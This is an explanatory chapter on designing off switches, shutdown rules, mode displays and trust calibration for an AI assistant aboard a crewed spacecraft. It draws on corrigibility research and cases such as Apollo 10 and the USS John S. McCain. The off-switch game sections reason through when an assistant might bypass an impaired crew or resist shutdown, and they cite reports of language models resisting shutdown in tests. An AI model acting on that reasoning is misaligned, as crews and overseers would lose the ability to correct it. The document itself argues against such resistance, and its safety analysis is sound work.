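A stop command won't work if the panel that sends it is broken. In September 2012 the cosmonaut Yuri Malenchenko tried to start the undocking of the third ATV, but the command apparently never reached the docking mechanism. The cause was trouble with a control panel in Zvezda, according to CBS News' *European cargo ship undocking aborted*. Controllers gave up for the day after about 45 minutes, which was fine because nothing was urgent. In an emergency, the crew would have needed another way to send the command.

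An off switch can also shut down a system by mistake. On 13 June 2007, all three computers that ran the station's Russian segment shut down. IEEE Spectrum's *Space Station* (2007) explains that a power monitor protected them from surges by sending a "power off" signal. The computers were supposed to back each other up, but one signal path led to all three. Moisture from a faulty dehumidifier corroded the connector, a wire short-circuited, and the computers received a false "power off" signal.

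Those computers helped control the station's orientation and ran equipment that supplied oxygen and removed carbon dioxide, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Troubles of an old space station*. The crew restarted them within a week by bypassing the power monitor with jumper cables. Officials first blamed electrical noise from a new solar wing, and finding the corrosion took much longer.

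James Oberg, a former mission controller who wrote the IEEE Spectrum article, thought the same failure on the way to Mars would probably have been fatal. That may be too strong, because the repair needed only cables the crew already had, and Route Fifty's *NASA helps review space station failure* (2007) cites NASA's statement that air and water were in no immediate danger. But the station also had a docked space shuttle to help hold it steady and a cargo ship that later brought new parts, and a Mars ship would have neither. Its backup computers should at least have separate off lines, so that one damp connector can stop only one of them.

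### The off-switch game

A simple controller has no way to interfere with its off switch. A more capable assistant might predict that someone will press the switch and plan accordingly. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study when such a machine would have a reason to leave the switch alone.

In the model, a robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure whether the action would be. The human knows whether it would be, but could not have written down in advance everything that makes an action good or bad.

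Suppose an assistant wants to shift the crew's air supply to a spare system. The move is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, and switching off is worth 0. If the assistant acts without asking, the expected value is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

If it defers to a crew that never makes mistakes, the crew allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the value is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

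The difference of 2 is the value of the crew's power to stop a bad action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad. The robot leaves the switch alone without a separate instruction to obey, because if the human switches it off, it can conclude that the action was bad.

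Real crews make mistakes. If this crew decides wrongly with probability *e*, it sometimes stops a good action and sometimes allows a bad one. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.1 × *e* × (−20) = 9 − 11*e*

This is more than 7 only while *e* is below 2/11, or about 0.18.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, let the error rate differ between good and bad actions. If the crew stops a good action with probability *g* and allows a bad one with probability *b*, deferring to the crew is worth 9 − 9*g* − 2*b*. A crew that approves everything without reading has *g* = 0 and *b* = 1, which gives 7, the same as if the assistant acted without asking. Deferring can be worse than acting alone only if the crew sometimes stops good actions.

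A rested, healthy crew might decide wrongly 5 per cent of the time, so deferring to it is worth 8.45. If lack of oxygen raises the error rate to 30 per cent, deferring is worth 5.7, and an assistant that followed the arithmetic would stop asking the crew. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this kind of conclusion. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

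This conclusion is dangerous on a spacecraft because the 0.9 is the assistant's own estimate. If a failed sensor has misled it and the real chance that the action is good is only 0.5, acting is worth −5 and deferring to the impaired crew is worth +0.5. The assistant, still using 0.9, would calculate 7 for acting and 5.7 for deferring, and go ahead. Its estimate of *e* could also be wrong, since a broken oxygen sensor could make a healthy crew look impaired. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent with too much confidence in its own evaluations will be hard to correct.

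The model also makes the human's decision the robot's only source of new information. If the robot could find out another way whether the action was good, it might do better to disable the switch, find out, and then decide. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a later result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even a machine with the right goals to resist shutdown. An onboard assistant would have a lot of private information, because it reads far more sensors than four people can. So designers shouldn't make its acceptance of shutdown depend on whether it calculates that deferring to the crew is best.

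### Whether an assistant should ever resist

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it or turn it off. It must not deceive or manipulate them, and it should repair a broken safety measure, such as an off switch, or at least report it. Any new program it creates must be corrigible too.

"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) considers rewarding a goal-seeking program for shutting down on request. If the reward is too small, the program gains by preventing anyone from pressing the shutdown button. If it is too large, the program gains by getting someone to press it, perhaps by behaving badly on purpose. The paper also considers adjusting the reward so that the program expects the same score whether or not the button is pressed, but then the program has no reason to make sure that any other programs it creates can be shut down.

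Shutting down an assistant may not stop the programs it has started, which could easily matter on a ship. For example, if an assistant writes a small program to run a heater overnight and an astronaut shuts the assistant down at midnight, the heater program may keep running. Separate software should keep a list of everything the assistant has started, so that one switch stops all of it.

Soares and colleagues left the problem open in 2015. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), offers a formal solution to a version of the off-switch game. The program has five goals, in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding lasting side effects, and doing its task. Nayebi weights them so that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer.

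Nayebi also proves that a perfectly corrigible program can still do harm, because it will obey a person who makes the wrong choice. To show that people benefit, Nayebi has to assume that they switch the program off whenever that would be better, and that doing so causes no harm on average. Both conditions come from work by Carey and Everitt, which *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) also summarises. A spacecraft designer can work towards both by providing displays that let the crew see when the assistant is going wrong and equipment that keeps running without it.

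These proofs are about simplified models, and nobody programs a language model with a ranked list of goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews tests from 2025 and 2026 in which some leading language models resisted shutdown in some artificial situations. Clearer instructions greatly reduced the resistance and sometimes eliminated it.

There is a strong case that an onboard assistant should never resist being shut down. The crew may be shutting it down because its reasoning has failed, and it would use that same faulty reasoning to decide whether resistance was justified. If it resisted, the crew could not tell whether it was protecting them or malfunctioning, and ground support could not find out in time. The assistant may object once and list what will stop working, but it should then comply.

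Thorstad points out, however, that resisting shutdown is not clearly wrong in every task, and some of the harder cases could arise on a spacecraft. Astronauts short of oxygen might turn off the assistant that is working to save them. One hostile or severely disturbed crew member might turn it off to hurt the others. In the game, that person always makes the wrong choice, so *e* = 1 and deferring is worth −2. If each of the four crew members is equally likely to answer and the other three never err, *e* is 0.25 and deferring is worth 6.25, still less than acting alone. If the assistant runs life support, turning it off could suffocate the crew even when there is a good reason to do so.

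In all these cases, though, the crew is harmed because it loses a protection that need not be part of the assistant. A small, verified controller on its own hardware can hold oxygen pressure between fixed limits, sound the fire alarm and close the vents after a leak, much like the simple backup in run-time assurance. The controller keeps working when someone shuts the assistant down, so the assistant can always allow the shutdown. If a confused astronaut turns the assistant off, the crew loses diagnosis and advice, but the oxygen still flows. A hostile astronaut also gains much less by turning it off.

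Shutting down the assistant after a fire or a collision could still kill the crew, who might survive only if something rations power among damaged systems for hours. A controller with fixed limits can't do that. But designers can keep reducing the harm from a mistaken shutdown by improving the basic controllers, whereas better controllers would do little against a faulty assistant that keeps running despite a shutdown command and can still send commands to the ship. That is a good reason to accept the risk of a mistaken shutdown, even though nobody knows how often either failure would occur.

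Designers must check that the ship can stay safe without the assistant for longer than the crew needs to take over. If the basic controllers can keep the air healthy for 12 hours and the crew needs three to set up manual operation, the crew has nine hours to spare. If the controllers last only one hour, the crew can't safely switch the assistant off, even if the rules allow it.

### Who may switch it off

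If the ship passes that test, any astronaut should be able to shut the assistant down alone. Requiring two people would prevent some mistakes, but it would also make the crew less likely to be able to shut it down when needed. If two astronauts must act together and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of being asleep, injured or out of reach, they will be unable to shut it down 19 per cent of the time.

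A physical cover is a simpler way to prevent accidents. The Abort and Escape buttons on the ATV panel had covers that an astronaut had to unscrew. Alexander Gerst, who trained on the panel, told ESA that the covers were a "psychological barrier" to make him ask himself whether he really wanted to press the button.

Turning off the simple protections should be harder, but not impossible, since they can go wrong too. The stall protection on Qantas Flight 72 was relatively simple, and it put the aircraft into a dive. Two people together could turn off a protection immediately, or one person could do it after a ten-minute alarm that the whole crew can hear. The delay gives the others a chance to stop a hostile or confused colleague, but still lets a sole survivor turn the protection off. Each machine also needs its own breaker that one person can use immediately, for example to cut power to a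 burning fan. These controls can't prevent a determined saboteur from physically damaging the equipment.

The ground may also find a reason to shut the assistant down, perhaps a pattern in weeks of logs. The ground's order should arrive through a radio link that the assistant doesn't control, or a faulty assistant could block it. If the crew is awake, they should decide whether to carry it out, as with any order that depends on the ship's present state. If nobody answers, the ground should at most isolate the assistant from its controls, so that it can still tell Earth what is happening on the ship. The ground should do this only after onboard checks confirm that the basic controllers are working.

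### Restarting

Once someone has shut the assistant down, it should stay off until a person restarts it. Many computer systems automatically restart a program that has stopped, which is useful after a crash but would defeat a deliberate shutdown. The switch should also cancel any commands still waiting to run, including those set to run after a countdown unless someone objects.

The crew should copy the assistant's logs to separate storage before restarting it, since a restart could erase the evidence of what went wrong. They also need to find out whether the fault is in the assistant or the switch. When computers on the International Space Station failed in 2007, the computers themselves were healthy and the power monitor was at fault. The crew bypassed the monitor with jumper cables, which brought the computers back but left them without protection against a real surge. They removed the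 last cables in August.

After a restart, the assistant should begin in isolation. It would read the sensors and offer a diagnosis, which the crew would compare with gauges the assistant doesn't control. If the two agree for a day or so, the crew could give back one function at a time, starting with those that are easiest to undo. A two-person rule makes sense for returning authority, because there is seldom any hurry and a mistake could bring back the original fault. The rule would need an exception for a lone survivor.

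### Drills with the assistant off

*The Law of Stop* notes that people lose vigilance when they watch a process that rarely needs them, and a crew might go a year without a reason to touch the switch. Michael Markus, an ESA trainer, said he and his colleagues repeatedly simulated ATV failures because real ones were so unlikely that people became complacent.

In one of Gerst's simulations, the cargo ship drifted out of its approach corridor. At that distance the rules called for Escape, but he noticed the ship was also moving a centimetre per second too fast, and pressed Abort. The exercise tested whether he could choose the right kind of stop under pressure. A crew with an assistant should likewise practise, with other alarms sounding, choosing between disengaging a function, isolating the assistant and shutting it down.

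Gerst's instructions said to press the Abort button again if it failed. A Mars crew needs more fallbacks, such as a second switch in another module, then the breaker that supplies the assistant's computer, and finally the network cable. The crew should test each of them, since an untested panel can fail, as Zvezda's did in 2012.

The crew should sometimes turn off the real assistant, because simulations include only the connections that engineers know about. They could start with an hour during a quiet stretch of the flight and work up to a full day and night. They would end the drill early if cabin pressure or carbon dioxide reached an agreed limit. A drill might reveal that the water recycler has been taking its schedule from the assistant since a software update, without anyone noticing. Engineers should find most of these connections on Earth, but later updates can add more, so the crew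 would need to repeat the drill after each major change.

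## When the crew misreads what the machine is doing

A crew that can isolate an assistant, restart it or give it extra authority for two hours also has to keep track of which mode the assistant is in. A mode is a state that determines how a machine responds to a given input and what it is permitted to do. If an astronaut says "switch to the spare pump", the assistant displays the procedure in one mode and starts the pump in another.

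In mode confusion, the crew believes the machine is in one mode when it is in another. A mode error is an action based on that mistaken belief. The textbook chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* defines it as carrying out an intention in a way that would suit one mode while the device is in another. The error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently in different modes, so neither "human error" nor "machine failure" fully describes it. Automation surprise is a broader term for anything automation does, or fails to do, that its users did not expect.

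Sarter and Woods (1993) studied these problems among airline pilots who used flight management computers, and titled one chapter "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" An autopilot can change mode by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude, so a pilot who has touched nothing can be wrong about the mode.

In pure mode confusion, the machine works as designed and the crew knows all its modes but is wrong about which one it is in. This is easy to mistake for ignorance or a fault. The Lion Air pilots had never heard of MCAS, so theirs was a case of ignorance rather than mode confusion. In a fault, the machine does something that its current mode does not call for. One test is to tell the crew which mode the machine is in. If its behaviour then makes sense to them, they were confused about the mode. Otherwise, they need training or the machine needs repair.

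Real cases often mix misreading with ignorance. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces mode problems to misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how the machine behaves in it, and failing to predict what comes next, and the second of these is close to ignorance.

### Apollo 10

In May 1969, the Apollo 10 crew rehearsed a Moon landing without touching down. Thomas Stafford and Eugene Cernan flew the lunar module low over the surface while John Young stayed in the command module. As they dropped the lunar module's lower half, the descent stage, before rejoining Young, the craft began to swing about at 19 degrees per second in pitch and more than 25 in roll and yaw, fast enough to make a full turn in about 14 seconds.

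The lunar module's backup guidance system had two modes that mattered here. "Attitude hold" kept the craft pointing the way it already was, and "automatic" turned it to face the command module. The crew intended to drop the stage in attitude hold. NASA's *Apollo 10 Mission Report* (1969) reconstructs what happened from the telemetry:

| Time relative to dropping the stage | What happened |
|---|---|
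| About 4 minutes before | The crew checked that the mode switch was in attitude hold |
| 51 seconds before | They began moving other switches so that the craft would obey the backup system |
| About 46 seconds before | The mode changed to automatic for three seconds, and the craft moved in all three axes |
| The next 40 seconds | The mode was attitude hold again and the craft behaved normally, but a gyroscope gave a false yaw reading, which the crew tested and correctly diagnosed |
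| 4 seconds before | The mode changed to automatic again |
| 0 | The stage dropped away and the swinging suddenly grew |
| About 24 seconds after | Both guidance systems were back in attitude hold |

The crew had checked the switch four minutes before the incident, and the telemetry shows the mode changing twice. Both are evidence against the common claim that someone had left the switch in the wrong position. NASA's report doesn't identify who touched it, though in a popular account one astronaut moved it and the other unknowingly moved it back.

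NASA reached its explanation mostly by elimination. The investigators knew of no switch failure that would have produced these readings. The affected circuits shared only four inches of wiring, and several specific kinds of damage would have had to occur there at once. They concluded that someone had moved the switch inadvertently, and that it went to automatic again while the crew was dealing with the gyroscope.

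The crew therefore had a fault and a mode confusion at the same time. The fault probably made the confusion harder to spot, because they had found a real defect that could explain some of the odd readings and so had less reason to check the mode. Stafford and Cernan tried to stop the motion by hand, but the guidance signals outweighed their commands. The craft steadied when it faced the command module, as it was supposed to in automatic mode.

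A wrong mode can also have no visible effect for a while. On the same flight, the lunar module's steerable antenna had a switch with automatic tracking at the top, "off" in the middle and manual pointing at the bottom. During one orbit, the signal reaching Earth faded a hundredfold over 13 minutes because the antenna was not moving. The crew said they might have set the switch to "off" instead of automatic, though a broken circuit would have had the same effect. At first the antenna happened to point almost straight at Earth, so nobody could tell from the signal that it wasn't tracking.

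### The USS John S. McCain

Early on 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48, according to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*.

Sailors could steer the ship or control its engines from more than one station on the bridge. The crew wanted to move engine control from the helmsman to a second sailor at the lee helm, a neighbouring station, and leave steering with the helmsman. Professional Mariner, drawing on the official investigation, reports that at 05:20:39 both the steering mode and the station controlling steering changed. The helmsman could no longer steer and thought the ship had lost steering.

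Steering was available throughout, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*. Someone at the lee helm had probably taken it over without meaning to. This was possible because the ship was in backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against accidental transfers.

Because the bridge team mistakenly thought they had no steering, they did not apply the right rudder that the ship needed to hold its course, and it began turning left, towards the tanker. Unequal throttle settings on the two sides and a brief left rudder command from another steering station also contributed. PassageMaker reproduces the investigators' finding that a button on the bridge would have restored control. Pressing it when the steering seemed to fail would probably have avoided the collision.

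Nothing was broken, and the crew's confusion came partly from ignorance. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was poor oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. Better training would have helped the crew suspect that steering had been transferred and press the button, but they would still have needed to see at a glance which station was steering.

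The mode's name may also have misled people. "Manual" suggests safety because a person is in control, but on this ship backup manual mode had less protection against mistakes. WorkBoat's *NTSB releases report on Navy destroyer John S McCain* notes that the NTSB recommended that the Navy use the computer-assisted steering modes except in an emergency. A spacecraft's displays should list which protections the crew loses when it selects manual control.

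### CIMON and the music

CIMON, the ball-shaped voice assistant that flew to the space station in 2018, is a much milder and less certain example. It spent about 90 minutes with the astronaut Alexander Gerst in its first session, according to *World premiere* (2018), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Gerst asked for his favourite song, listened to 46 seconds of it and asked CIMON to stop the music.

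Johnson (2018), in *CIMON the European space robot cops an attitude in first test run*, reports that CIMON followed an instruction to start taking video, then suggested singing along with some favourite hits. When Gerst said "Cancel music", CIMON replied, "I love music you can dance to," according to Quartz's *There's an AI robot sulking in the international space station*. Gerst told a colleague that the video stream was working properly but that CIMON was still talking about music. The robot also kept floating back to a different position in the cabin.

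CIMON may have been stuck in some kind of music mode, but its developers did not say so. ESA described the session as a success, and DLR's slides, *Project CIMON* (2020), list music among the functions demonstrated. Neither explains the strange replies. CIMON's successor had more sensitive microphones and more stable software, according to DLR's *CIMON-2 is on its way to the ISS* (2019), but that doesn't show whether either had caused the problem.

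The software might have picked out the word "music" in "cancel music" and treated it as a request for more. Or a reply to an earlier sentence might have arrived late, because the speech software ran on computers on Earth. IBM's *CIMON, the AI-powered robot, launches a new era in space travel* says engineers had cut the time for an exchange from 8–10 seconds to 1–2, but a reply could still overlap the next instruction. Separate programs also handled speech and movement, so one could have been doing what Gerst asked while the other was still responding to something else.

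CIMON's replies gave Gerst almost no information about its state. It asked him to be nice and mentioned his stomach rumbling. A line of text reading "music off, video streaming" would have been more informative. CIMON had also acknowledged the order to stop the music, but an acknowledgement shows only that a machine has registered a command. The crew needs separate evidence that the machine's mode has changed.

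### Comparing two diagrams before flight

Engineers can find many mode confusions before anyone flies. They draw one diagram of the machine, showing every mode it can be in and every event that moves it to another. They then draw a simpler diagram of how the crew believes the machine works, based on the manual, the displays and interviews with the astronauts. A program starts both diagrams in the same mode, runs every possible sequence of events through them, and reports any sequence that leaves them in different modes.

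John Rushby developed methods of this kind around 2000, as did Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, working together. Their examples included aircraft autopilots. Bredereke (2004) applied a similar method to a robotic wheelchair that shares control with its user.

Suppose an onboard assistant has three modes: advise, act after approval, and act alone. The crew chooses between them with a knob. If only the knob can change the mode, both diagrams follow it and always agree.

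Suppose an engineer adds a rule in case the whole crew is asleep: if a request goes unanswered for ten minutes, the assistant switches from "act after approval" to "act alone". The rule isn't in the manual, and the assistant doesn't announce the switch.

| Event | The machine's mode | The mode the crew has in mind |
|---|---|---|
| An astronaut sets the knob to "act after approval" | Act after approval | Act after approval |
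| The assistant asks to run a routine test, and the crew is too busy to answer | Act after approval | Act after approval |
| Ten minutes pass | Act alone | Act after approval |
| An astronaut opens the casing of the spare pump to clean it | Act alone | Act after approval |
| The main pump slows down | Act alone: it starts the spare pump | Act after approval: a request should appear first |

The astronaut may lose a finger even though nobody has forgotten anything and every part has worked as designed. The program would report the mismatch in the third row. It can do this without any information about pumps or fingers, because the crew's diagram has no arrow for the ten-minute rule.

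An announcement would add the missing arrow and remove the mismatch only if the crew heard it every time. Engineers should therefore run the comparison again with an event called "the crew misses the announcement", which brings the mismatch back.

It would be safer to remove the rule and leave the assistant in "act after approval" all night. The mode the crew has learned would include any protective steps the assistant may take after an unanswered countdown, so nobody would wake up to a different mode. Those steps could include starting the spare pump, but only if a sensor shows that the pump's casing is closed.

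It is also dangerous for the assistant to have less authority than the crew thinks. If a sensor fails and the assistant silently drops from "act alone" to "advise", the crew may leave a pump unattended because they think the assistant is controlling it, while the assistant only displays a recommendation that nobody reads. Checking only for cases where the assistant has more authority than the crew thinks would miss this.

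The method depends on an accurate diagram of what the crew believes. Four astronauts may each believe something different, and each may remember the manual differently after two years. The method also covers only the software that sets the assistant's modes and permissions, because nobody can diagram everything a language model might say.

### Modes that no knob shows

An assistant built on a language model has further modes that the crew can easily overlook. Its answers can depend on which version is running, whether it remembers earlier conversations, whether it can reach a larger model, and whether it is treating the situation as an exercise. Even with only two settings each, these four factors would combine with the three levels of authority to make 48 modes. No crew could keep all 48 in mind, but a computer can quickly check them against the crew's beliefs.

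An assistant's software version can change just before the crew needs it. CIMON received a software update before Gerst first switched it on, according to Airbus (2018). An update might improve an assistant's answers overall but make it worse at a task the crew has learned to trust it with. A backup computer that missed the update would still run the old version, so a crew that switched to it in an emergency would change versions without realising it.

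The assistant's documents also have versions. Bensch, Bensch and colleagues (2024), in *AI Assistants for Spaceflight Procedures*, report that CORE, a document-searching assistant, can use a revised procedure as soon as someone adds it to its database, without retraining. This is useful, but the same question can then get a different answer overnight even though the model hasn't changed. In a test, CORE could say when the emergency resuscitation procedure had last been updated. Because an astronaut performing resuscitation won't stop to ask for that date, an assistant should show it beside every procedure.

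Many ordinary requests depend on the assistant's memory of the conversation. The developers instructed CORE to reply with either the next step of a procedure or the first. If an assistant like this restarted halfway through a resuscitation and lost the conversation, "What's next?" could bring up step 1 when the patient needed step 5. The crew would be using the same words and hearing the same voice as before the restart. Language models can also lose older parts of a long conversation without restarting, because they can process only a limited amount of text at once. An assistant could reduce the danger by repeating the last completed step before giving the next one, and by storing the crew's place in the procedure outside the model.

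The connection to a larger model can come and go. Bensch and colleagues propose putting speech recognition in the spacesuit and running a larger language model at a nearby base, with a fast radio link between them. They also note that small models can run on mobile devices. A designer might let a small model in the suit take over when a hill blocks the link. If it used the same voice, the astronaut might not notice that a less capable model was answering. At Mars, the crew should also be able to see whether an answer came from the onboard model or from a larger one on Earth using old data.

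Because a realistic drill produces false readings, the assistant might mistake it for a real leak and close real vents. The assistant might also mistake a real leak for a drill and describe the danger as simulated or hold back a warning. A language model might guess which is happening from clues in the text, such as a scenario that seems too neat, without the crew knowing it had guessed. Designers should therefore keep the drill setting in separate software, show it to both the crew and the assistant, and prevent anything connected to simulated readings from sending commands to real equipment. If a sensor outside the simulation detects danger, the drill should end automatically with a loud announcement.

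Even a change of tone can act as a hidden mode. Bensch and colleagues interviewed an engineer who thought it might feel wrong if an assistant spoke calmly because his heart was racing and differently because he was an hour behind schedule. It could also mislead him, because if the assistant softens its voice for a stressed astronaut, a calm voice no longer shows that the problem is minor. Most participants preferred a neutral assistant, especially in emergencies.

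### When a command from Earth changes the mode

The crew will probably notice if an out-of-date order starts a pump, and the error is limited to that one action. An out-of-date order to change the assistant's mode may have no visible effect when it arrives, but it changes how the assistant handles everything that comes later.

Suppose the one-way delay is 20 minutes. At noon the assistant is in "act after approval", and the ship reports this to Earth. Houston receives the report at 12:20 and immediately orders "act alone" for the cooling system, because the crew has a busy afternoon. At 12:30 an astronaut sets the assistant to "advise" and starts work on the pump. The order arrives at 12:40. If the software applies the order, the assistant can start the pump while the astronaut is working on it, and Houston won't see the result until 13:00.

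Such overlaps need not be rare. If the crew changes modes six times at random during a 16-hour day, the chance of at least one change in any given 40-minute period is about 22 per cent.

Apollo 10 had a harmless version of this problem without any signal delay. The flight plan told the crew when to switch the command module's radio from receiving the lunar module's data to measuring distance, but the times were about 12 minutes early because they were based on a schedule that no longer matched the flight. The crew followed the plan, so the recording stopped more than seven minutes before an important engine firing, and NASA lost the data.

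A counter can catch outdated mode commands. The ship adds one to the counter whenever anyone changes the mode, and sends the number to Earth with its other data. Houston includes the latest number it has seen in each mode command. If Houston's command contains 41 and the ship's counter is at 42, the software holds the command and shows it to the crew.

Comparing mode names would be less reliable. Between noon and 12:40, the crew could have switched to "advise", opened the pump and switched back to "act after approval" with the casing still open. The mode name would match the one Houston saw, but the counter would be at 43.

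Commands should also name the intended mode. If Houston sends "switch to the other mode" and the crew has already switched, the command undoes what the crew did. If someone opens the casing without changing the mode, the counter can't detect it, so the software still has to check the equipment before it acts. The counter also blocks some harmless commands, and Houston loses another 40 minutes on each one if nobody on board is free to approve it. An expiry time would stop old commands from taking effect after a long interruption, such as a solar conjunction.

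### Design rules and what they cost

The best protection against mode confusion is to have few modes. But a crew benefits from being able to set each system separately, for instance by taking the cooling pumps away from the assistant while leaving it the heaters. Ten systems with three modes each have 59,049 possible combinations. A single setting for the whole ship has only three options, but a crew that distrusts the assistant with one pump then has to take everything away from it. A reasonable compromise is one setting for the ship and a permanently visible list of exceptions, kept short enough to read at a glance so that the crew doesn't end up with too many modes again.

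The assistant should never change mode without telling the crew. Only a person should be able to raise the assistant's authority. The assistant may lower its own, but it must announce this and keep the message on display until someone acknowledges it. Announcements interrupt work and wake people up, and one more message is easy to miss when 30 alarms are sounding. The current mode should also have its own display, away from the alarms, so an astronaut who missed the announcement can still see which mode the assistant is in. That takes up panel space, and people may stop looking at a display that rarely changes.

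Before a risky job, the crew should ask for a readback, in which the assistant states its mode and the astronaut confirms it. The readback has to come from the permission software and the equipment, not from the language model, which might just repeat what the crew asked for. For the Apollo 10 antenna, a useful readback would have included whether the antenna was moving as well as the position of the switch. At ten seconds each, 20 readbacks a day would take about 60 hours over a three-year mission. Astronauts would also start confirming readbacks without listening, so the crew should save them for work such as opening a pump or handing control to someone else.

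When the software can't determine which mode it should be in, perhaps after a restart or because two computers disagree, it should fall back to the mode with the least authority. In the three-mode example that is "advise". The crew also needs a single control that switches to this mode from any other, so that they don't have to work out what the machine is doing before they can stop it. The crew should practice using this control in drills, because the McCain had a button that would have restored steering, but nobody pressed it.

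When the assistant falls back, equipment it was protecting may suddenly be left unattended. The simple controllers that keep air and temperature within limits must keep running, and the announcement should list what the assistant has stopped doing. In the last minute of a landing, when nobody could take over in time, the fallback should be a verified backup controller instead of "advise".

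## Relying on the assistant as far as it deserves

An astronaut who knows which mode the assistant is in may still not know whether to believe it. When it reports a blocked filter, the crew can act on the report, check it or ignore it, and any of these could be a mistake.

### Trust, reliance and liking

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain and there is something to lose. Reliance is what people do with the system's advice. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) call it misuse when people rely on automation inappropriately, and disuse when they reject help it could have given. They argue that trust guides reliance when a machine is too complex, or a situation too unexpected, for people to understand the machine completely. A crew working with a language model on a damaged ship would face both conditions.

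Overtrust means expecting more from a system than it can deliver, and undertrust means expecting less. Overtrust often leads to misuse and undertrust to disuse, but not always. An astronaut who distrusts the assistant may follow its advice because there is no time to check it, and one who trusts it completely may still check because the flight rules require it.

Liking an assistant is also different from relying on it. A crew might enjoy talking to it but never let it control the air supply, or follow its advice every time despite finding its voice irritating.

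Trust calibration is the match between how much people rely on a system and how reliable it is in the case at hand. *The More You Know* (Kraus, 2019) describes the ideal in terms of trust, which should correspond exactly to the system's capabilities and actual performance. For a spacecraft, it makes more sense to look at reliance, because an astronaut's opinion of the assistant affects the ship only when somebody acts on it.

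An average can hide poor calibration. Suppose eight faults in ten are familiar, and the assistant correctly diagnoses 95 per cent of those but only 40 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. Overall, it is right 84 per cent of the time. A crew that treats every diagnosis as 84 per cent certain will waste time checking familiar faults and accept too many wrong answers about unfamiliar ones.

Calibration also doesn't mean following advice as often as it is right. If a fault has two possible causes and the assistant picks the right one 80 per cent of the time, a crew that always follows it is right in 80 per cent of cases, while a crew that follows it in a random 80 per cent of cases and picks the other cause in the rest is right in only 68 per cent. To beat 80 per cent, the crew needs some way of telling which answers are doubtful.

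### Why a good detector raises mostly false alarms

Even an accurate detector can look unreliable if faults are rare. Suppose one check in 1,000 coincides with a real fault. The assistant detects 99 per cent of real faults, and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the checks where nothing is wrong. In 100,000 checks, it would produce these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
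| Real fault | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No fault | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, or about 9 per cent. More generally, if *p* is the share of checks that coincide with a fault, *h* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

At one check an hour, a three-year mission would have about 26 real faults and 260 false alarms, or a false alarm every four days. After a few months of this, many people would respond slowly or not at all. Any single alarm would probably be false, but ignoring it would still be a mistake. With these numbers, responding is worthwhile whenever missing a real fault would do more than about ten times as much harm as answering a false alarm. A two-minute look at a gauge is easily worthwhile if it could prevent the loss of an air scrubber, but powering down half the ship for a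 day might not be.

Lee and See point out that reliance is often a matter of degree, although discussions tend to simplify it to switching automation on or off. A crew can rely partly on an alarm by doing an easy check each time it sounds and holding off on a more demanding response until the check confirms the fault. When a danger develops too fast for a check, the ship needs safing that acts first.

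The crew should also trust the assistant much more when it reports no problem than when it raises an alarm. Of the 98,902 checks that raise no alarm, only one misses a fault. A general feeling about whether the software is "reliable" is therefore a poor guide to how much to trust either result.

Even if the assistant caught every real fault, the share of its alarms that were real would still be 9 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise that share to about half, but doing so usually means missing more real faults. Adding a second check with the same accuracy would help more. When both gave an alarm, the fault would be real about 91 per cent of the time, provided that their errors were independent. They would not be independent if both checks used sensors that report through the same faulty data unit, like the one behind the ammonia alarm of 2015.

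### Daphne-AT in the laboratory

People can calculate how far they should rely on a detector. A team led by Daniel Selva at Texas A&M University has spent years testing a diagnostic assistant called Daphne-AT to find out how people actually use it.

Daphne-AT reads a stream of life-support measurements, such as oxygen and carbon dioxide levels. If a value leaves its normal range, the assistant alerts the crew, compares the pattern with those of known faults, suggests a cause and brings up a procedure. It draws on a knowledge graph, a store of several hundred linked facts about equipment, anomalies and repairs. Selva told the podcast This Week in Space (2025) that the team built Daphne-AT more to study how people work with an assistant than to make the most advanced one possible.

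The first laboratory experiment had 12 participants with scientific or technical backgrounds and an average age of about 25. They worked in a virtual model of the HERA habitat and followed the same repair procedures as its crews. Each person took part in two sessions, one with Daphne-AT and one without, with five anomalies in each.

In *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, Josan, Dutta and colleagues report that participants correctly resolved an average of 4.1 out of five anomalies with the assistant, compared with 2.7 without it. The assistant also reduced their average workload from 66.0 to 45.5 on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. If the assistant had no effect, each difference would be at least this large in only about two of every thousand such experiments. More than 70 per cent of participants considered the assistant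 reliable and trustworthy.

*Virtual Assistant for Spacecraft Anomaly Resolution* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants also worked faster with the assistant. Their overall situational awareness (their grasp of what was going on) did not change significantly, but two parts of that score improved: how well they understood the situation and how much of their attention it demanded.

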